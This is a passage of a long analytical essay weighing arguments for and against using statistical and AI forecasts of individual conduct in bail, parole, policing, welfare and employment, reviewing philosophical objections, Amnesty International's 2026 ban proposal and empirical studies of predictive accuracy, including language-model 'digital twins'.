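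The chapter distinguishes two ways in which rules can be arbitrary. Officials may apply a rule inconsistently, so that similar people get different results, or they may apply it consistently but without a good reason, like a coach who picks a track team by the color of the runners' sneakers. Software largely solves the inconsistency. Forecasting models use a fact only if it helps predict the outcome, which seems to be a reason for using it, but that reason is only as good as the choice of outcome. If arrests are a poor measure of crime, a rule that predicts arrests well still lacks a good justification.

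People also need a way to contest a rule or add information it overlooks. The chapter describes an automated system for deciding who should receive a state-funded caregiver. The system included a question about foot problems, and an assessor recorded that one person had none because the person was an amputee. A human official who saw the whole case could have recognized the absurdity, but the form had no place for the explanation.

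Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan want deployers making consequential decisions to explain how the forecast outcome serves goals that everyone affected can accept, test how the system works in practice and give people a way to change the result. These demands can conflict. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, uses age, which defendants cannot change. Facts that people can easily change give them more control but are also easier to manipulate.

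Having an official make the final decision isn't enough to justify a forecast. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, found no sign that arbitrary choices between models systematically determined applicants' results. But it warns against treating this as a general endorsement of human oversight, and cites research by Ben Green showing that institutions have repeatedly used such oversight to legitimize flawed systems. Narayanan describes vendors who promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print that makes a human responsible.

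### The burden on human decisions

One objection is that this standard is one-sided. If a court must prove that a model is accurate and fair but may keep using judges whose accuracy nobody has measured, it may reject a model that would have reduced the number of people jailed. The New York bail study suggests that this reduction could be large.

The bureaucratic account's reply is that human decisions already carry a burden of justification. Judges hear arguments, give reasons and face appeals because people are opaque and prone to error, and a model that replaces part of their work should meet similar demands. This argument works fairly well for courts, though appeals mostly catch individual mistakes and reveal little about a judge's overall accuracy. It works less well for employers because, as the chapter concedes, private companies are often free to make poorly reasoned decisions, so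 a manager may owe an employee no explanation. The chapter still argues that companies owe people reasons when the stakes are high, but that would be a new burden on managers as well as on models.

Wang and colleagues answer part of the objection by allowing that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. As alternatives, they suggest simple published categories, or lotteries among qualified applicants for scarce places, though they accept that a lottery may not suit bail. To apply their test fairly, a court would also have to measure its judges' decisions. Otherwise the default would protect existing practice even if it is no better.

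### From help to punishment

Another objection is that a tool approved for a helpful use may end up being used for something else. Barabas and colleagues cite cases in which judges referred at sentencing to scores meant to guide probation, much as Loomis's judge did. A single label can also cover both helpful and controlling uses. "Supervised release" meant counselors and social services in a pilot program in Queens, New York, but electronic monitoring in Cook County.

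The risk-need-responsivity model is especially prone to this problem. To help someone, officers ask about drugs, money, friends and state of mind, and the answers create a fuller file for anyone who later wants to punish or exclude that person. An employer that surveyed its staff about stress to offer support would have the same problem.

Defenders of the middle position can reply that a deployer must justify each use separately, since their definition of predictive optimization includes both the forecast and the decision. Under that rule, a score approved for assigning drug treatment would need fresh approval before a judge could consider it at sentencing. Estimating benefit instead of risk would also help a little, because how much someone would gain from treatment is a weaker sign of how dangerous they are than a risk score. But a common way to estimate benefit is to forecast the outcome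 with and without treatment and take the difference. The forecast without treatment is an ordinary risk score, so a judge or manager could still use it against the person unless the agency deletes it or restricts who can see it.

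## The case for forbidding forecasts even when accurate

The third camp thinks the practice is wrong in itself, even if a deployer can answer all 27 questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated instrument gives each of 100 defendants a 90% risk of violence. A judge who jails them all will jail about ten people who would have harmed nobody, with no way to tell which ones. More facts might reduce that number, but the third camp would object even if it fell to zero, because none of the defendants has yet committed the violence the judge wants to prevent.

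### The chance to choose otherwise

The law professor Barbara Underwood argued in *Law and the Crystal Ball*, a 1979 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, that officials who decide how to treat people by forecasting their conduct, even accurately, treat them as predictable objects instead of people who can choose. Someone with every risk factor in the file may still walk away from a fight. Courts respect that choice when they punish only people who stay and fight, and they take it away when they detain people on a forecast.

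Underwood's argument has to concern what officials do with a forecast, because being predictable doesn't make anyone less able to choose. People forecast each other's conduct constantly, and nobody minds. Someone who leaves a wallet on a friend's kitchen table is forecasting that the friend won't take it, and the friend is still free to take it. Jailing someone because of a forecast removes the chance to prove it wrong, while offering the same person a drug program leaves that chance intact. Read this way, the argument covers control decisions but not offers of help. It also applies to a parole officer's hunch as fully as to a score, so anyone who accepts it has to give up control decisions based on human predictions as well as those based on software.

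The presumption of innocence, which requires the state to prove a crime before punishing anyone for it, does not clearly settle whether to forbid accurate forecasts. Some legal theorists would extend it to crimes that nobody has committed yet. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner discuss this idea as a "presumption of harmlessness" in their 2014 book *Preventive Justice*. The U.S. Supreme Court read the presumption of innocence more narrowly in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), treating it as a rule about the burden of proof at trial, with no bearing on the rights of people in jail awaiting trial.

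Presumptions also give way to enough evidence. If a jury may convict someone because it is 95% sure they committed a crime, a supporter of forecasting can ask why a judge who is 95% sure someone will commit one must let them go. One answer is that the kind of evidence matters. *What's Wrong With Racial Profiling?* (2007) observes that most people think the police may stop and search someone only if that person's behavior suggests they have committed a crime or are about to. On this view, police who see a man trying the doors of parked cars may stop him before he steals anything, but they may not stop him merely because he resembles men who have stolen from cars.

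### Evidence about a group

Philosophers have tested that distinction with invented cases. In one, from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the organizers of a rodeo take money from 499 people, issue no tickets and count 1,000 people in the seats. They sue one spectator for not paying. Since 501 of the 1,000 got in free, the spectator more likely than not owes the money, which is usually all a civil court requires. Yet few people think the organizers should win.

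In Charles Nesson's case, published two years later, the probability is much higher. A distant witness sees 25 prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner slips away and hides, and the other 24 kill the guard. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid, so each is 96% likely to be guilty. Most people would refuse to convict a prisoner on that figure, though they might well convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 96% of the time.

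In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain how a witness's report differs from a statistic. Suppose a cab hits a pedestrian at night, and Red Cab runs 60% of the cabs in town. A witness who reports seeing a red cab probably does so because the cab was red, but Red Cab's share would be 60% whichever company's cab hit the pedestrian. Thomson concluded that evidence against a particular defendant should be causally connected to what the defendant allegedly did.

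David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a more practical reason in 2012. If the rodeo's organizers could win a lawsuit against any spectator by counting seats, paying at the gate would not protect anyone from liability, and people would have less reason to pay. Likewise, punishing people on evidence that would be the same whatever they did gives them less reason to obey the law.

Both explanations are relevant to forecasts. A future crime can't have caused anything in a defendant's file, but a plan to commit it can. A threat against a witness, for example, is evidence of an intention that could also lead to an attack. Being 20 years old is not evidence of a plan, and a 20-year-old can't reduce the effect of age on the score by behaving well. Old convictions fall in between, because they record the person's own acts, but the person has usually already served a sentence for them.

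The same reasoning extends to algorithms that allocate loans, jobs or public services. If a model sorts applicants by facts they share with earlier borrowers, a lender who relies on its output alone has purely statistical evidence about each applicant. The usual defense is that using the model increases the share of correct decisions. The rodeo's organizers could offer the same defense, because suing all the spectators would give the right result for 501 of them, and suing nobody for only 499. Anyone who finds those lawsuits unjust already believes that the number of correct decisions isn't all that matters.

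Frederick Schauer gave the best-known reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that all evidence rests on generalizations. Jurors believe an eyewitness because people who stood that close, in that light, are usually right. If Schauer is right, there is no separate category of individual evidence, only better and worse generalizations, and people who use a calibrated model at least know how good theirs is. One of his examples is the American rule that made airline pilots retire at 60, although many could have flown safely for years longer.

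Schauer is right that we can't rule out evidence just because it is statistical, as juries convict people on DNA matches whose weight depends on how rare a genetic profile is. But Thomson's distinction still holds, since DNA is normally at the scene because somebody left it there. The pilots' rule is also easier to accept than a risk score, because every pilot who keeps working reaches 60, so the rule eventually burdens all of them, while a risk score burdens the same sort of people each time.

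### Treating someone as an individual

People who object to forecasts often claim a right to be treated as an individual. Loomis argued in his appeal that scores based on group data had denied him an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge may consider such scores alongside other information, but it saw a possible problem if a score decided the sentence.

The right to be treated as an individual is less clear than it sounds. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011, in *"We Are All Different"*, that treating someone as an individual means considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this definition, a judge who ignores a good forecast fails to treat the defendant as an individual, and a model that uses 300 facts about someone treats them more as an individual than one that uses nine. An employer could also cite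 the definition as a reason to read its employees' messages, which people who claim the right are unlikely to want.

Benjamin Eidelson's definition is closer to Underwood's concerns. He says that treating people as individuals means giving weight to how they have used their freedom to shape their lives, and respecting their ability to make further choices. His definition would count against using someone's age or neighborhood, but less clearly against using a record of missed hearings. Neither definition supports a ban on every forecast, but Eidelson's would forbid using some of the facts that make forecasts accurate.

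### How likely is likely enough

Most people accept that the state may sometimes confine someone who has done nothing wrong. Governments quarantine travelers who may carry a dangerous disease, though most turn out to be healthy. Anyone who accepts quarantine accepts that a probability of harm can justify confinement, and can disagree only about how high the probability must be and what terms the confinement must meet.

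Quarantine has much better terms than jail. It ends when the incubation period does, and a test can often end it sooner. It carries little stigma, and governments can compensate people for lost wages. An infected traveler can also spread the disease while trying hard not to, whereas a defendant who might commit a robbery can decide against it. Quarantine is therefore a good precedent for short and humane confinement of people who pose a grave danger, but a poor one for ordinary pretrial jail.

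Insurance is an even weaker comparison. Car insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers crash more, and most people tolerate this. But a careful 20-year-old who pays the higher price may still drive. In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, Harcourt (2006) adds that early insurers' forecasts were fairly static, while police profiling changes the behavior of both the people it targets and the people it ignores.

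The legal scholar Sandra Mayson has asked how great a risk would justify pretrial detention, and Pollanen reports that she found no agreed threshold in American law. Other areas of law offer only rough guides. Civil courts generally require a probability above 50%, and in *Addington v. Texas* the Supreme Court required the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence before a state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital. But these standards describe how sure a court must be of a fact. A court could be very sure that a defendant has a 12% risk of violence and still not know whether that risk is high enough to justify detention.

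Pollanen's figures imply a PPV of 12% for the COMPAS flag where violence is rare, which means detaining about eight people to prevent one arrest for violence. In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Mayson proposed that the state should detain a defendant for being dangerous only if it could also justify detaining an equally dangerous person whom nobody has accused. Most people would be appalled if the police jailed eight unaccused residents of a town to prevent one assault, so this test would rule out much current practice. It would still allow detention when the danger is extreme.

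In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson argues that officials should treat a high risk score as a reason to help. Mayson doesn't conclude that courts should return to intuition. For someone in the third camp, offering help may be the best use of an accurate forecast.

### When accurate profiling raises crime

Harcourt's objection doesn't depend on whether a forecast wrongs anyone. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he argues that police who concentrate on a group with a higher crime rate may increase crime overall, even if they are right about the group's rate. Police have limited resources, so watching one group more closely means watching everyone else less. If the people watched less respond more strongly to the change in policing, they will add more crimes than the police deter in the group watched more.

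Suppose a city has two groups, and 8% of the 200,000 people in group A carry illegal drugs, as do 6% of the 800,000 in group B. Police make 100,000 searches a year, at first searching 10% of each group. They then forecast, accurately, that searches in A will find drugs more often, and move 20,000 searches from B to A. If every ten searches in B had been deterring one person, group B now has 2,000 more offenders. The total number of offenders in the city rises if it takes more than ten searches to deter one person in A, and falls if it takes fewer.

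| | Offenders in A | Offenders in B | All offenders | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before profiling | 16,000 | 48,000 | 64,000 | 6,400 |
| After, if 20 searches in A deter one person | 15,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 6,750 |
| After, if 10 searches in A deter one person | 14,000 | 50,000 | 64,000 | 6,550 |
| After, if 5 searches in A deter one person | 12,000 | 50,000 | 62,000 | 6,150 |

If people in A respond weakly, the police catch 350 more offenders while the city has 1,000 more. If they respond strongly, crime falls and the police catch fewer offenders. A police department that measured its success by arrests would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases. Harcourt's 2006 paper on counterterrorism has a similar hypothetical, in which the profiled group starts with 1.5 attacks per 100 million people and everyone else with 1. When the profiled group responds less to searches, the average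 rate rises from 1.15 to 1.3.

Whether this happens in practice depends on how different groups respond to policing, and Harcourt says nobody has reliable data on that. In *Minority Report* (2011), he offers the "reasonable and conservative guess" that groups with higher crime rates respond less, because whatever drives them to offend more probably also makes them harder to deter.

Some of the limited evidence contradicts the guess that groups who offend more respond less to penalties. In December 1996 Israel raised the fine for running a red light from 400 to 1,000 shekels, and the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and Bruce Sacerdote measured how different groups of drivers reacted. Young drivers ran more red lights than others and responded more to the higher fine. Drivers with convictions for property crime also ran more red lights, and responded about as much as the general population.

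*Profiling for crime reduction under severely uncertain elasticities* (Davidovitch and Ben-Haim, 2008) used these data to model how police might divide their effort. Drivers aged 17 to 30 were 14.5% of the population, and the model's best estimate was that giving them 26.8% of enforcement would minimize violations. However, a small mistake about how drivers respond could make the result worse than forecast. A smaller shift, to 20%, was a safer way to achieve a modest reduction. The exercise was hypothetical because traffic cameras can't choose drivers by age, but it shows that profiling a high-offending group can also reduce offending.

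Peter Moskos, reviewing Harcourt's book, found the argument more intriguing in theory than in practice. Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, is more favorable and concludes that in every controversial case there is no reason to think profiling helps. That is a fair criticism of police forces that have never checked whether it does. But without that evidence, Harcourt can't show that profiling does harm either, so his argument supports requiring evidence better than it supports a ban. It also applies more directly to searches, tax audits and workplace monitoring than to bail, because a jailed defendant can't rob anyone outside, however responsive he is to policing.

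Harcourt goes further than most people in this camp. When Chicago began using a risk model to choose which young people should get mentoring, he called it the hardest case for a critic of prediction. He still opposed it because he thought moving resources away from lower-risk children would probably harm them more. He would invest heavily and equally in all of them. Here too, the conclusion depends on how much each group gains from the help, which a city could measure.

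Harcourt doesn't want to replace models with human judgment. Shalizi notes that Harcourt thinks this would replace forecasts the public can examine with ones it can't. Sapir similarly argues in *Against Prevention?* that Harcourt's critique applies equally to experts' predictions. Harcourt wants officials to stop forecasting where they can, and he devotes the last chapter of *Against Prediction* to the merits of choosing at random. Random searches have the practical advantage of showing how common an offense is in each group without the distortion that selective searching creates.

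### Amnesty International's call for a ban

In June 2026 Amnesty International called on all governments to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, a ban that would go well beyond the limits some laws already set. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) defines risk profiling as assessing how likely a person or group is to break a law or rule. The ban would cover simple scoring rules as well as machine learning, even if a human made the final decision. The accompanying announcement, *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026), also asks authorities to stop the development, production and sale of such systems.

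Amnesty argues partly from principle that choosing people for investigation because they resemble past offenders punishes them for belonging to a statistical group and denies them the chance to defy the pattern. This is close to Underwood's objection. Amnesty adds that the harm begins before any official reviews the case, because the person selected is already under suspicion. This is its strongest reason for rejecting human review as a safeguard, and it would apply even if the model were well calibrated.

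Other arguments are about error. Like Wang and colleagues, Amnesty objects to poor stand-ins for the outcome, such as agencies counting honest mistakes on benefit forms as fraud. It also finds many false positives and little evidence that profiling reduces offenses. These criticisms are serious, but Amnesty overstates them when it asserts that a simple correlation reveals nothing meaningful about how likely someone is to break a law. Correlations can support good forecasts without a causal theory. A falling barometer helps predict storms, and even Burgess's crude parole table separated the best risks from the worst. Amnesty surveyed 133 peer-reviewed publications and consulted outside experts for *Automating Suspicion*, but it investigated no new individual cases.

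One argument for forbidding forecasts is that past policing and poverty shape the data, so models tend to select people from groups that have already suffered discrimination. Removing race from the data doesn't solve this, because spending patterns, living arrangements or missed medical appointments can act as proxies for it. Better calibration wouldn't solve it either, since a group's recorded rate of an offense can be higher because of how the state has treated that group.

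Amnesty's legal conclusion combines all three kinds of argument. Human rights law allows a government to treat groups differently if it has a reasonable and objective justification. Amnesty weighs the harm of profiling against its aims and its doubtful effectiveness, and finds no such justification. If a government could show that profiling led to large and lasting reductions in violence, the legal case for a ban would be weaker, though the objections of principle would remain.

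Amnesty's proposed ban doesn't cover employers. Outside law enforcement, social security and migration, Amnesty asks states to require safeguards such as transparency, remedies for people harmed and participation by those affected. Its position on forecasts used to dismiss staff or pass them over is therefore close to the middle camp's. Forecasts of union organizing raise a further objection, even when accurate, because the law protects organizing.

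## How accurately one person's conduct can be forecast

Some objections to forecasting individual conduct apply no matter how accurate the forecasts are. The rest of the dispute depends on how often a forecast about a particular person is right. Most of the evidence comes from criminal justice and is fairly consistent.

### What the validation studies found

Researchers who test these tools usually report the AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools, which is typical. They also cite a review of nine instruments that judges use in sentencing, where AUCs ran from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Among studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75, so the most extreme results were probably due in large part to small samples. An older review pooled 68 studies from thirteen countries and found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general,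 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offenses.

An AUC of 0.70 means that if a court had two defendants and knew that exactly one would reoffend, choosing the one with the higher score would be right 70% of the time, which is clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. But a judge normally has one defendant and wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, which the AUC does not measure.

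If the scores of future offenders and non-offenders follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.70, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of non-offenders will catch about 29% of future offenders, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. A stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of non-offenders has a ratio of 5.7 but catches fewer than 6% of future offenders. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6 at the thresholds courts use, which roughly matches this calculation.

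### How often a flag is right

The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) follows from counting correct and mistaken flags. Let p be the base rate, s the share of people who will do the thing whom the tool flags, and q the share of everyone else whom it flags. Correct flags then make up s × p of the whole group, and mistaken flags make up q × (1 − p), so

PPV = sp / (sp + q(1 − p))

Dividing the top and bottom by sp, and writing LR for the likelihood ratio s/q, turns this into the formula already applied to COMPAS:

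PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (1/LR))

A hypothetical flag that catches 40% of the people who will commit the predicted act and wrongly flags 10% of those who won't has a likelihood ratio of 4. The COMPAS flag for violence in Broward County performs similarly. The table shows the results of applying the hypothetical flag to 1,000 people.

| Base rate | Will do it | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Flags that are right |
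|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 12 | 97 | 18 | 11% |
| 15% | 150 | 60 | 85 | 90 | 41% |
| 39% | 390 | 156 | 61 | 234 | 72% |

The tool is equally good at telling people apart in all three rows. Only the base rate changes, from a typical rate of arrest for violence before trial (3%) to the share of people released from Catalan prisons who returned within five years (39%). If an agency buys a tool because it worked well at predicting something common, then uses it to predict something rare, it should expect most of the tool's flags to be wrong.

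The formula also gives the likelihood ratio a tool needs for its flags to be right at least half the time. The ratio must be at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the base rate, which is 1.6 when the base rate is 39% and 32 when it is 3%. For flags to be right 75% of the time at a 3% base rate, the ratio must be 97. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75% on average. Under the bell-curve assumption, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 could reach a ratio of 32 only with a threshold so strict that it caught about one in 50,000 of the people who would go on to be violent.

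A common remedy for a disappointing tool is recalibration, which adjusts its scores to match how often people actually offend. This makes the scores more accurate as probabilities, but Pollanen proves that it can't make the tool better at telling people apart, because it leaves them in the same order. Suppose a tool gives some defendants a 30% risk and only 10% of them offend. After recalibration, their scores will be 10%. A court that lowers its threshold to match will flag the same people and make the same mistakes. A court that keeps its old threshold will flag fewer people, but it could have done that without recalibration by raising the threshold.

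The proof covers only adjustments that preserve the order in which people are ranked. Adjusting scores separately for men and women, or adding a new fact to the file, can change that order and so might improve a tool.

The formula holds for any flag, including a judge's hunch. Pollanen's conclusion that current tools can't support confident decisions to detain people for rare violence also depends on measurements, which are less certain. Pollanen calculated a likelihood ratio directly only for COMPAS in Broward County and relied on published AUCs for other tools. Many assaults never lead to an arrest, so some flags counted as wrong were probably right.

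Base rates come only from defendants whom judges released, a problem known as selective labels. If the jailed defendants were more dangerous, the true base rate is higher and a tool needs a weaker signal. Pollanen replies that doubling the rate from 3% to 6% would still require a ratio of about 16, and cites Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), who found that releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. Pollanen also argues that courts don't need the tool if judges are already jailing the most dangerous people. This is less convincing, because in the New York bail study judges released many of the defendants whom the model rated riskiest.

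Pollanen proposes printing a plain warning on risk reports. At current accuracy, judges would read that a "high violence risk" flag is correct about one time in nine. People who want to permit forecasts and people who want deployers to justify them could both accept the warning, since it costs almost nothing and leaves the decision to the judge.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Courts' tools use few facts, and more facts might improve them. The best-known test of this idea before 2025 was the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran in 2017 and reported in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families from the birth of a child. Research teams received thousands of facts about each family, collected between birth and age 9, along with the outcomes at age 15 for some of the families. They had to forecast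 those outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes were the teenager's grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced material hardship, an eviction, a layoff or job training.

The organizers held back a final set of outcomes, so no team could adjust its model to fit them. The 160 teams that entered used methods ranging from ordinary regression to machine learning. Salganik and colleagues scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than guessing the average for everybody.

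The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Those four included eviction and layoff, the outcomes most like the single events that courts and employers try to forecast. A simple model that used four facts, including the mother's education, did almost as well as the best entries. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such contests can show, calls the results "sobering".

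*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports similarly low accuracy, with a median R² of 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the models did no better than guessing the average, though a few outcomes were much easier to forecast. On outcomes that were also in the Challenge, the models performed about as well as the winners.

Such forecasts could be poor for two reasons. People with identical files may end up differently, in which case no model can do better without new facts. Or a model may fail to learn the pattern in the facts it has, in which case a better method or more cases would help. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families at length to investigate this in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). They concluded that researchers should expect many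 life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, notes that the six years between the last data collected and the outcomes left plenty of time for unrecorded events. It also notes that the teams' errors were very similar, and that some people seemed hard for every team to predict. If the methods had been at fault, different methods would probably have failed on different people.

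The Challenge's results are a good reason to doubt that a longer questionnaire will make a tool much more accurate, but they don't show how much a far larger set of records could improve accuracy. A few thousand families is a small sample when each has thousands of recorded facts, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, notes that many of the answers were missing. Forecasting a teenager's grades six years ahead may also be harder than forecasting whether someone will come to court next month.

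### When equally accurate models disagree

When accuracy is limited, several models may be about equally accurate and still disagree about a particular person, which researchers call model multiplicity. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied it in RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi scores each inmate on 43 items, of which 20 can't change, such as age at first offence, and 23 can, such as education. Staff use the result when advising on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation.

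The researchers gathered records of 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffending if they returned to prison within five years to serve a sentence for a new crime, which 39% did. This is a better measure than arrest because it normally requires a conviction. The rules for deciding who counts are complicated, so the researchers wrote a program to apply them and checked that its results matched those of the officials who apply them by hand.

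They then trained new models on earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom returned to prison. The table applies the error rates from that test to 1,000 people, 290 of whom return.

| Tool | Returners flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as prisons use it | 46 | 37 | 55% |
| Boosted trees | 255 | 331 | 44% |
| New point-based models (average) | 241 | 305 | 44% |
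| Lowest score from 78 point-based models | 200 | 197 | 50% |

Singh and Castillo consider the new models much better than RisCanvi, which misses 84% of the people who return. They prefer to average the shares of returners and non-returners that a tool classifies correctly, which gives RisCanvi 55% and the new models about 70%. But the new models flag so many more people that, at the thresholds tested, their flags are right less often than RisCanvi's. Which tool is better depends on whether the prison is more worried about missing people who will return or about keeping in people who won't. Boosted trees, the complex kind of model that did well in the New York bail study, had no clear advantage over adding up points.

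The search also produced 78 point-based models that were almost as accurate as the best one on the training data and had similarly small differences in error rates between groups. Any of them would have been a reasonable choice, although they weighted the same facts quite differently.

In theory, such models could disagree a great deal. Suppose three models make predictions about the same three people, and each gets one person wrong. If all three are wrong about the same person, they agree about everyone. If each is wrong about a different person, two models picked at random agree only a third of the time. Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest possible agreement for any number of models. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the new point-based models, agreement could be as low as 54%.

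In the 2019 test, two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time, mostly because the models tended to be wrong about the same people, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge were. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. For the others, whose scores were mostly close to the threshold, the result depended on which model the prison chose. Someone in this group who was refused parole could fairly object that an equally good model would have classified them differently.

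For these cases, Singh and Castillo propose a lowest-risk rule. The prison would run all 78 models and give each inmate the lowest score, so that it flagged people only when every model did. They base this on the principle in criminal law that doubt should favor the accused. In their test, the rule reduced the share of people wrongly flagged among those who did not return to prison from 43% to 28%, but it increased the share of people missed among those who did return from 17% to 31%, which could mean more crime. It did better overall than averaging the models or choosing one at random, partly because most people don't go back to prison and the models tended to overestimate risk.

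The rule of choosing the lowest score makes sense for control decisions, where an overestimate harms the person. For an offer of help, an underestimate may harm the person more, and the argument for the rule no longer applies.

The researchers studied one tool in one place and tested only point-based models. They also required every model to give lower scores for progress in prison, which may have made the models more alike. Earlier studies using COMPAS data found more disagreement between models. The researchers did not check whether a model outside the 78 would have cleared a given person, so the share of people whose result depends on the choice of model could be higher than 30%.

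### Messages and population registers

Text could hold much more information about a person than a court file does, and AI models are now good at processing it. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with messages from low-security correctional facilities in the American Midwest. As part of their therapy, residents there write each other short notes praising good behavior or correcting bad behavior. The study used about 206,000 notes and the later records of 2,631 residents. Within three years, 22% of the women and 25% of the men were back in prison.

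The researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018, to turn the messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then trained a model to forecast return to prison from those numbers. Models that used only the facts known when residents arrived, including a total score from the Level of Service Inventory, had an AUC only slightly above 0.5. With the messages, the best models reached 0.70 to 0.72. Notes that a resident received from other people were at least as useful for the forecast as notes that the resident had written.

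This is a large improvement, but from a very weak starting point. An AUC of 0.72 is within the range of ordinary instruments that use a few facts from a court file. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the people who stayed out would correctly flag about a third of those who went back, and about half of all flags would be correct. The messages seem to have made up for a poor file, and the study can't show what they would add to a good one.

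Nath and colleagues suggest using such scores to direct extra attention to residents at higher risk. A prison could also use them to decide whom to keep. Residents who knew that might write more carefully, which would make the notes less useful for both forecasting and therapy.

In 2023 Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues published life2vec, a model built like a language model but trained on Danish population registers of health, work and income instead of text. The registers covered about six million people. The model forecast which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years more accurately than existing methods did. But death isn't conduct, and health records contain direct evidence of illness, while registers contain no comparable evidence that someone is about to commit a first assault.

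### Language models as digital twins

A "digital twin" in this research is a language model that is given information about a real person and is meant to answer new questions as that person would. Companies want twins for market research. If they worked well, an employer or police force could ask someone's twin how that person would behave.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI twin of each person. On a standard social survey, the twins predicted participants' answers 83% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Twins given only demographic facts reached 74%.

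Kinzinger and Hartmann built their own twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%. The highest correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which measures how well the twins predict who scores higher than whom, was 0.59.

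A model can predict a person's answers accurately by knowing how people usually answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2025 evaluation by Peng and colleagues in which digital twins built from more than 500 answers per person were 74.8% accurate. Twins given only 14 demographic facts were 74.6% accurate, twins given no information about the person were 73.4% accurate, and random answers were 62.9% accurate. Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of people.

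Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues found the same problem in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026). They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The models often gave answers close to the population average. For openness to experience, one model, Gemma, had an average error of 0.49 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's average error was 0.50, but its error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores and 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Longer texts didn't reliably help. The models were old by late 2026, and the researchers allow that newer ones may do better.

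Tests with newer models suggest that outdated models aren't the only cause of the problem. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) recreated 12 psychology experiments with digital twins. In one experiment, rewording a choice had a similar average effect on people and twins, but the twins gave almost no information about which people would differ from the average (a correlation of 0.003). The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In a further test of six models, including GPT-5.4, newer models improved some results but didn't reliably solve this problem.

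*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested how well AI models could predict whether each of 30 people would buy each of 20 products at a given price. A small model given each person's full survey history was right 56% to 57% of the time, and larger models given the same history did not do reliably better. When the researchers replaced the history with a few relevant answers and a rule for using them, the small model's accuracy rose to between 62% and 63%. The people themselves gave the same answer 85% of the time when asked again later, so even the best model failed to predict much of what was consistent in their choices.

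Even a good twin of this kind would be weak evidence about rare conduct. Survey questions cover opinions and habits that people already have, and they usually have a few common answers. Whether someone commits an assault depends partly on a quarrel that hasn't happened yet and on who else is there. A forecast of the average person's conduct would barely help find the 3% who will be violent, and those people are likely to be unusual in ways that a twin misses because its answers tend toward the average. A twin's accuracy also can't be converted into a likelihood ratio for a rare act.

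### What would settle the question

None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026. Better models may find more in the same messages and files, but they can't find facts that the files don't contain. It is still unclear how much of the error comes from the models and how much from the files. Researchers could find out with a large forward-looking test.

Suppose researchers recorded a model's forecast of violence for each of 10,000 people awaiting trial, with the threshold for flagging someone fixed in advance. If 3% went on to be violent, or 300 people, and the model flagged 20% of those, it would identify 60. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 60 of the other 9,700. The researchers would need to compare the result with a simple rule based on age and past convictions, and repeat the test in another place and a later year.

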